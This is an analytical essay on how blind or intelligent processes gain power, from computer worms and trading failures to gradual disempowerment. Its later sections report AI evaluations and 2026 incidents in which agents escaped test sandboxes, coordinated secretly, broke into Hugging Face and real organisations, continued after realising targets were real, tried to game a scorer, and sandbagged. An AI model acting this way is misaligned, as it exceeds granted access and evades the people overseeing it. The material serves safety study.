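The worm sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. Of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one try in 57,000 would succeed, which makes this a 16-bit search. At the average early rate of about 4,000 tries a second, the first copy would need around 14 seconds to find a vulnerable machine. Then two copies would be searching, then four, and so on. After about three minutes, the worm was sending so many copies that it ran short of network capacity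 and its spread slowed.

Slammer's traffic alone shut down cash machines, led to cancelled flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, although the worm carried no instructions to delete or steal anything. Network operators stopped it by blocking the kind of message it used. Owners could clear it by restarting an infected machine, but the machine would catch it again unless they also installed the repair Microsoft had published six months before the outbreak.

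Ten minutes is far too short for people to analyse a program and agree on a response, so the worm had almost finished spreading by the time they reacted. The supply of vulnerable machines limited its spread, because the worm could not find a different flaw and move on to other software.

### Who supplied the intelligence?

A defender of premise 2 can answer that a clever person wrote each worm. *The internet worm*, an analysis of the Morris worm's code, attributes its methods to "a knowledgeable insider". For example, the worm guessed passwords from lists of words, and some sites reported that it quickly found more than half of theirs. That worked because Morris, not the worm, knew that people choose bad passwords.

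The worm showed no sign of learning. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 attempts over 12 hours on machines that it could not infect. One of its methods worked on only one of the two types of computer it could run on. Spafford notes that a programmer could have adapted that method to the other type within hours, but the worm kept using it unchanged. The worm also contained a routine for sending messages to a computer at Berkeley, but a mistake in the routine prevented any from arriving, and no copy of the worm ever fixed it.

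In terms of the staged search, Morris and Slammer's unknown author each crossed the wide gap by writing a working program. Random guessing would never have produced Slammer, because it is 3,008 bits long and half of the program wouldn't spread half as well. The remaining step, finding victims, was short enough for blind search with copying.

So premise 2 is false if it means that an unintelligent program never gains power. Both worms took over thousands of computers that nobody had given them, without a world model or any knowledge of what they were doing. Morris also lost control of his worm and could do little more than phone a friend. A better version of the premise would be that an unintelligent program gains only the power that somebody has already built it to take. This version is less reassuring, because people do build such programs, and one badly chosen number in the code can make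 the result far worse than they intended.

The worms' power was narrow, though, because they used infected computers only to make more copies of themselves. An intelligent program with 75,000 computers could do anything with them that their owners could. It could rent them out, read the files on them or run more copies of itself to plan the next step.

### A rule that buys electricity

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose software attracts computers by offering a reward, rather than by breaking into them. About every ten minutes, the reward goes to whichever computer first finds a number that passes a mathematical test. The only way to find one is to guess, so people known as miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses. Every two weeks or so, the software adjusts the difficulty to keep the average at ten minutes. If the number of machines doubles, the test becomes twice as hard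 and the network uses more electricity to produce the same number of coins.

In April 2025 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 0.5% of the world's consumption. Nobody decided that it should use that much. The total follows from what miners can earn:

most electricity miners can afford = yearly income from mining ÷ price of electricity

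Since April 2024, the Bitcoin software has issued about 450 new coins a day. If a coin sells for $100,000, miners earn about $16 billion a year from new coins. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for about 330 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Actual use is lower because miners also have to buy machines and want a profit. If the coin price rises, miners can afford more electricity without anyone changing the software.

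The arrangement also recovers from disturbances. When China banned mining in 2021, the network's guessing rate fell by about half, but it returned to its earlier level around the end of the year because miners moved their machines or bought new ones abroad. No part of the software planned this recovery, which happened because thousands of people each noticed that mining had become more profitable.

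By the test used for the trading program, the electricity Bitcoin uses isn't acquired power, because the prospect of getting more doesn't influence anything the software does. People supply the electricity because they want the coins. They also supply the intelligence, by finding cheap electricity and designing better chips. The software can't use the electricity for anything except guessing. Bitcoin does show that a fixed rule can attract large resources if it pays people to bring them, and that there may then be no single owner who can stop it.

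### Grey goo and mirror bacteria

Grey goo is a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever material they find. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He calculated that if each machine could copy itself in a thousand seconds, one machine would become over 68 billion in ten hours, and the swarm would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. He added that the machines would run out of raw materials long before that.

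Nobody has built such a machine or shown that one could work outside a laboratory. It would have to find energy, digest many different materials and avoid being eaten by bacteria, without any intelligence. Bacteria have been copying themselves using material from their surroundings for billions of years without consuming the planet, because food runs out and other organisms eat them. This doesn't prove that grey goo is impossible, since evolution has produced only designs that it could reach in short steps. But doubling times alone aren't much evidence of danger. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that an accident of this kind was unlikely because factories wouldn't need free-living replicators.

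Mirror bacteria are a more serious possibility because they would start from a design that already works. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its internal chemistry would work just as well, but the viruses that attack bacteria, and much of the immune system of animals and plants, might not recognise it because they identify their targets partly by shape.

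Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria could escape many of these natural controls, spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror life. The group recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work.

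How far the bacteria would spread depends largely on food. Many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, but some, such as glycerol, have no handedness. The scientists judged that these were plentiful enough to make the danger real, and that engineers could also equip the bacteria to use ordinary sugars. No experiment with a living mirror cell can test this safely.

Nobody had made a mirror organism when the warning appeared, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict, because individual mirror-image molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs and can't reproduce by themselves.

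Creating a mirror bacterium would take intelligence, as writing the worms did, but the bacterium would need none to spread afterwards. It would also improve through natural selection once it was loose, which Slammer could not do.

### When a blind process can grow

A blind process can gain power if it makes copies of itself, has an environment the copies can use, gets rewards along the way and has enough time. Plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. The Slammer worm didn't need to learn, because a person had already finished its design and there were 75,000 machines it could infect. Cyanobacteria evolved without a designer, but they had oceans to spread through and hundreds of millions of years to do it.

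The wing program has none of these advantages. It doesn't copy itself, and designing a better wing doesn't get it another computer. Its lack of intelligence is therefore only part of why it stays harmless, and its owners could remove the other reasons without making it more intelligent.

Suppose the program's owners run a thousand versions of it, let each version alter its own code at random, and give more computers to whichever versions report the best wing designs. Versions that exaggerate their results will get more computers and leave more copies. Later versions will exaggerate in ways that are harder to detect, since the owners will delete the ones they catch. Eventually the program might obtain a lot of computing power by what looks like fraud, even though no version has an internal representation of computers, owners or lying.

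The earlier test for acquired power would miss this, because no version of the program acts on the *prospect* of more computers. The test should also cover selection, so that a process counts as acquiring power if past gains in power explain its current behaviour. By that standard, the wing program would have acquired its computers just as bacteria acquire resistance. The owners could prevent this by building a few of the winning wings and measuring them before handing out more computers.

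## What happens when unintelligent systems are given power

The wing program's owners would give computers to whichever version reported the best results. People regularly hand over power on similar grounds, often to much simpler programs, so we can test premise 1 on real cases as well as imaginary devices like the Outcome Pump.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. On the morning of 1 August, SMARS received 212 small customer orders and turned them into over 4 million trades.

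The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the failure to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg couldn't detect that an order was complete, so it kept sending small orders.

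This went on for 45 minutes, at an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices too.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't shown on the monitoring screen or connected to the router. At that morning's average rate, an automatic stop at $2 million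 would have halted the router in about a second. Instead, staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets (SEC, 2013). The SEC's account is detailed, but Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

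### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person standing between a machine and a disaster comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the West were very tense, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

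The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov mainly reasoned that a real attack would begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, according to press reports cited by the journalist Don Sweeney.

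There is little reason to doubt that the alarm happened and that Petrov correctly judged it false, although much of the detail comes from interviews he gave long afterwards, and one semi-official Russian account puts the incident in July. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is much weaker. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not for a launch on satellite warnings alone. Petrov told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. Even if one had, the General Staff would probably have gone no further than a preliminary command to ready its forces.

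Petrov had an idea of how a country would start a nuclear war, while the detector could only classify flashes of light. This kind of knowledge is valuable even when a detector is very accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and a detector always catches it but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. If an alarm launched missiles automatically, the launch would almost certainly be a mistake, even though the detector is right on 99.9% of nights.

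Knight's staff had three quarters of an hour to respond and still did worse than Petrov, who had only minutes. This was partly because confusion and delay were fairly safe in Petrov's case, since Soviet missiles stayed in their silos unless somebody ordered a launch. Knight's router kept trading until somebody stopped it, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

### Malfunctions and wrong targets

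Neither case quite fits premise 1, because neither system was successfully pursuing a wrong target. The satellite system was supposed to detect launches, and it made an error. Power Peg also had a sensible target, filling customers' orders, but Knight had removed the part that stopped it, so it just repeated itself. One could call it an optimiser with a broken sensor, like a thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 10 degrees, although once the room is far too hot, more heating no longer moves the room towards the temperature anyone set.

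Knight's failure therefore supports a simpler claim than premise 1, that a process with enough power can do great harm without optimising anything.

Malfunctions and wrong targets also need different remedies. Knight could have stopped the extra trades by putting the counter back. But if Knight had told a program to maximise the number of trades because the firm earned a fee on each one, the program would have passed all its tests, and faster servers would have made it do more damage. To stop the damage, someone would have had to change the target.

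Real cases of a system successfully pursuing the wrong target are easier to find among institutions than among simple programs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. The companies achieved their aim, which was profit, while smoking killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century.

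Tobacco executives were intelligent, unlike Power Peg, but no single mind directed the industry. If one executive had refused to sell cigarettes, the company would have replaced them, and if one company had closed, its customers would have bought a rival's brand. Like Flint's building crew, the industry returns to its course after somebody removes a part.

### The production web

In the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. An ordinary example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to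 persuade one member to stay away.

Critch's main example is a story he calls the production web. Software firms sell a program that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster that way. In time they can mine, build and manufacture without outside input. They give their former workers generous pensions and sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

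Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition removes slower ways of producing things. By the time people agree that the companies should stop, governments can't shut them down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival.

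Some critics think that the story depends on ordinary misaligned AI, with the competition as background, because an AI that did what its company's shareholders wanted would notice that the oxygen was running out and tell the board. Critch answers that meetings with the board slow a company down, so each board tells its AI to act without consulting it, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same. Each AI follows its instructions, and the oxygen runs out because the companies cannot reach an agreement.

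Whether this happens depends a lot on what it costs a company to keep people safe and in charge. Imagine two equal groups of companies. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, and the other grows more slowly because it spends money on people:

| Growth of the second group | Its share after 50 years | Its share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 39% | 1% |
| 5% a year | 9% | almost nothing |

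If one group makes a single payment of 1% of its capital to look after people, and both groups then grow at 10%, the group that paid keeps almost half of the total for good. Critics expect something close to this, because a rich automated economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Critch agrees that the cost is tiny in the long run, but he thinks ruthless companies would have a large advantage early on. Nobody has measured that advantage, so the plausibility of the story depends on a guess about its size.

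### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a more general mechanism that doesn't require runaway factories. They argue that economies, cultures and governments stay roughly in line with human interests partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so can't treat them too badly. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI replaces most human labour and judgement, both shares could fall a long way.

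Suppose a government considers neglecting its schools and hospitals, which would make its citizens 10% less productive. If taxes on their work provide 60% of its revenue, neglect costs it 6% of its revenue. If they provide only 5%, with the rest coming from AI companies, neglect costs it 0.5%. That is probably less than the government would save, so it could have a financial reason to let schools close even if nobody in it wished people harm.

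Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army, and they have less reason to listen to anyone else. But even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. A government with automated forces could do without their consent.

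Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people don't starve, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require an AI that seeks power, or a sudden jump in ability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable". But although people give the machines this power, it could hardly happen with stupid programs, because the machines have to be good enough to replace people in most of their work.

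Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account always makes things worse. In his view, it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but people would normally organise, fight back and change course. People also act on what they expect, just as depositors who fear a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, so major conflict over AI could begin well before machines can replace everyone.

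Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mainly to explain that it might fail because companies can lobby against restrictions and governments can use AI to break up protests. Jedlička's historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, don't show that it would succeed. Timing seems important, since a strike works best while employers still need the strikers.

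Other critics doubt that humans would lose power at all. People would own the AI systems and could have them invest on their behalf, so if the systems did what their owners wanted, the owners would stay in control. On this view, gradual disempowerment is either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among a few rich people. Defenders reply that ownership can become a formality. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or what it spends. The critics answer that Parliament beheaded one English king and drove out another, so the monarchy didn't lose its power through a gradual, unnoticed drift.

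The critics have the stronger argument about owners, who would have every reason to notice and object, but that argument is less comforting for everyone else. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on shares or a state payment has nothing to fall back on if somebody takes that away.

### How much, how fast, and whether people can take it back

Knight's loss is easy to break down:

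total loss ≈ loss per minute × minutes until somebody stops the system

How much a system loses per minute depends on how much control people have given it and how fast it acts. A clerk making the same mistake by telephone might have placed a few wrong orders before someone noticed. The router had direct access to the exchanges and no overall limit on what it could spend. Rules on where automation may be used would reduce the control people give such systems, and a $2 million automatic stop would have halted the router sooner.

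The formula assumes that someone can stop the system without unbearable losses. Knight could disconnect its router and lose some business, but people in the production web can't shut down the companies that supply their food. A slow process can therefore do more harm than a fast one if people come to depend on it before they see the problem.

Dependence can also grow without anyone deciding to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work that machines will soon do, possibly before the machines can do it well. After twenty years, a power company might have the legal right to switch off its control software but little practical ability to do so, because it would have no engineers who could run the grid by hand.

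### Delegation follows apparent competence

People wouldn't knowingly put a program that fails at most things in charge of a power grid, but they might well choose one that had run a smaller grid for years without an accident. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI systems prove effective, companies and governments will face growing pressure to delegate to them, because anyone who keeps slower human decision-makers will fall behind rivals. This argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements.

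Intelligence can also lead to power that a system never sought. A capable program might end up controlling a great deal because people keep finding it useful.

Better programs should make fewer mistakes, but people may respond by giving them more to control. A crude trading program with a 1% chance each year of losing the $10 million it manages has an expected annual loss of $100,000. If a better program has a 0.1% chance, but its owners give it $1 billion to manage, the expected annual loss is $1 million, ten times as much.

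A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a program fails on a fraction p of days, its chance of getting through n days without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has probability p of failing each day, its chance of running for n days without a failure is about 5% when p is 3/n. So 1,000 days without a failure is still barely compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% a day, or roughly one failure a year. This also assumes that the next day will be like the earlier ones, and Knight had changed its router's software in the week before its failure.

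A system can seem competent without being intelligent. Knight trusted its router because the router had usually worked, and the designers of the Soviet satellites were proud that a computer, not a person, judged whether an attack had begun. Simple systems can get a lot of power by seeming competent, but usually for one narrow task. A more intelligent system can seem competent at many tasks, so people have reasons to put it in charge of more things.

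People may also give power to the wrong system. If a company tests a thousand systems and promotes the one with the highest score, it selects partly for ability and partly for errors in the test, as in the best-of-n example. A system whose target is slightly wrong could get the highest score because the test counts its mistakes as good results, even if it never deceived anyone or sought power.

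## What tests and incidents show about AI systems gaining access

A company that promotes the best of a thousand systems has usually tested how well they do their work, but not whether they can obtain things they weren't given. Researchers now test this ability too, mostly by telling AI systems to break into computer networks built for the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each discovered that systems they were testing had attacked real targets.

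This evidence bears on whether intelligent programs become powerful, the half of the argument that premise 2 leaves out. The power here is access, meaning the ability to use a computer, an account or a file.

### What a clean test needs

To see what ability contributes, researchers would give a weak model and a strong one the same network connection, instructions, safeguards and computing budget, and compare how far each gets. Then they would take a single model and change what it starts with. Suppose the results, in steps completed out of 32, looked like this (the numbers are invented):

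| | Sealed computer | Computer with a network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 2 |
| Strong model | 1 | 20 |

Greater ability adds one step on the sealed computer and 18 on the connected one. Most of the 20 steps need both the ability and the connection, so asking what share of them is due to intelligence makes little sense.

Researchers also have to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. They measure ability by telling the model to break in. To measure tendency, they have to give it some other task, leave an unauthorised route open and see whether it takes that route without being told to.

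A model that does badly on a test on purpose will score below its real ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that some models can do this when told to. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning about doing this unprompted, though the automated monitor could have missed some cases.

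### Tests of self-replication

A program that copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running has acquired power, as the worms did. It is harder for a language model to copy itself than for a worm, because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) fill a very large file and need expensive hardware to run.

*RepliBench*, AISI's set of 86 tasks in 20 families, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers and staying there. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

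The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing, and worst at installing themselves and staying put. That matters because a copy needs every stage to work. Suppose a model has a 90% chance at each of two early stages and a 30% chance at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but its chance of getting through all four is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 7%

AISI had also simplified the tasks, and a real attempt would have to go undetected throughout. AISI therefore thought the models it had tested, released up to October 2025, were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It had no evidence that any of them had spontaneously tried to replicate.

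Other tests suggest that ability isn't a single quantity. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, ran eight models in a controlled command-line environment, and 26 of the 40 pairings of model and task succeeded. Efficiency affected the results more than raw capability did, which fits the definition of intelligence as optimisation divided by resources.

The website Live in the Future reports that a later study found a steeper rise, from about 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand. The Claude models couldn't copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, a different model already stored on the machine.

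### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI's best evidence on ability comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

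This comes close to the first half of a clean test. The agents all started with a foothold in the same network and instructions to attack it, and AISI gave these models up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With the same access, the stronger models got further.

Ten attempts per version is a small sample, though. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. The average number of steps is probably a better guide than the number of complete takeovers.

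Small improvements in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain. If each of 32 steps had the same chance p of success and one failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be p³². Raising p from 96.3% to 98.4% would then double the chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry some of them, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a system that never quite takes over a network into one that often does.

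*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance also rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the computing they used, with no sign of levelling off. This resembles the blind searcher, who could open a lock with one more switch each time the number of robots doubled. The comparison is part of the second half of a clean test, since computing is a resource that people supply. A fuller test would also vary the foothold each model starts with.

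The test skipped the step of gaining initial access, which is a serious limitation because that is often the hard part. The network also had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The first version failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

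Defences seem to make a difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on realistic networks and found that they could exploit real flaws and get past some host defences. But the systems missed hidden ways in, lost track of what they were doing in long attacks, and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure. Results also varied a lot between runs.

AISI also has a larger collection of short cyber tasks, and it measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the collection is now too easy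 to measure the strongest models.

These abilities soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI later found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only four to seven months behind the best models on its cyber tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all those tests, the model had instructions to attack. The incidents of July 2026 provide some evidence about what models do when nobody tells them to attack a real target.

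The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific software flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. In early July OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

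*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the episode for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task.

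Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. Many agents didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes agents that knew enough to break into another company's servers and were wrong about how OpenAI would score their work. Because of this mistake, they continued the attack for days after they had the flag. The scorer never checked the method, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

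Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect login details, information and access that might be useful to the group. They may have worked out for themselves that access would be useful, which would be instrumental convergence. A simpler explanation for at least part of the behaviour is that they were repeating what they had been rewarded for in training. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for ways to cheat. Both explanations could be true, and the incident doesn't show how much each contributed.

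Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents involved rarely gave up and had very large computing budgets. A weaker system might not have found a way out, but an equally capable one might not have either if it had less time or a task it could do.

Wijk and colleagues doubt that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, could have managed some of what the group achieved. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. After OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software service that agents were using, a new set of agents built another within days.

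About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The split depends partly on how many copies of each model OpenAI started, so the internal model was not necessarily 19 times as likely to attack.

In a later, more informative test, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model's ability was presumably the same, so most of the difference came from the setting. OpenAI made this comparison itself, after the fact, and has an interest in showing that its product is safe.

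The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the internal model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. They were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet.

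The techniques were basic, so these cases depended more on the open connection and on what the models believed than on exceptional skill.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In all four of its runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It needed an online account to publish the software, and after several failed attempts to get money for one, it found a free route. The newest model, an internal research version, broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

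These incidents can't establish whether more capable models are better at recognising when to stop, because each model faced a different scenario. Anthropic itself warns that this was not a controlled comparison. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals, since the models were trying to do the task they had been given. That is a fair account of the early part of each run, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held the false belief.

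### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran cyber challenges 122 times across seven models. Information Security Buzz reports that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to see how they would behave. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. For example, they tried to deceive software maintainers and to get malicious code into a public project. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

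This incident is closer to a clean test of tendency than the other two, because seven models faced the same kind of challenge with internet access. According to AISI's report, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, so the other five models took none.

Ability alone can't explain the difference between the top two models, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to attack Hugging Face two weeks earlier. The 17 to 2 count also doesn't measure how much more likely one model is to misbehave, because one persistent run can contribute several actions and a model that gets more runs has more chances to do so. AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes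 that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

Rates from different organisations are even harder to compare. Agents acted without permission in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's six runs are about 0.004% of those it reviewed. This roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how much the agents differed in danger. AISI gave its agents internet access and a challenge that seems to have encouraged unauthorised actions, and it counted failed attempts. Anthropic searched a huge collection of runs for successful break-ins.

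### How much of the access was given

In each incident, people had already supplied part of what the agents used:

| Incident | What people supplied | What the agents gained without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Large computing budgets, a shared software service, reduced safeguards | Contact with one another, the internet, Hugging Face servers, control of an OpenAI research cluster |
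| Anthropic's tests | An internet connection left open by mistake, no product safeguards | Login details and data from real organisations |
| AISI's tests | Internet access on purpose, some safeguards disabled | No known access, because the attempts failed |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of AI systems acquiring power. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they chose many of their actions to gain access. Unlike the Morris worm, the attack had not been written for them by a person. An unintelligent program probably could not have done the same unless a person had first designed each part.

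Sceptics can fairly answer that these incidents fell far short of a takeover. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Most of those in the Hugging Face attack stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because something external ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents later gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI began shutting down the tests after an alert on 19 July. None of the three incidents shows an AI system keeping control of resources after people acted to take them back.

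However, people were sometimes slow to notice that there was any access to take back. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

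## What each view implies for reducing the risk

When OpenAI shut down its tests, it limited the agents' power by removing their access, but the models were as capable as before. Developers can also limit intelligence by using weaker or narrower systems, or limit optimisation by building systems that stop short of the highest-scoring option.

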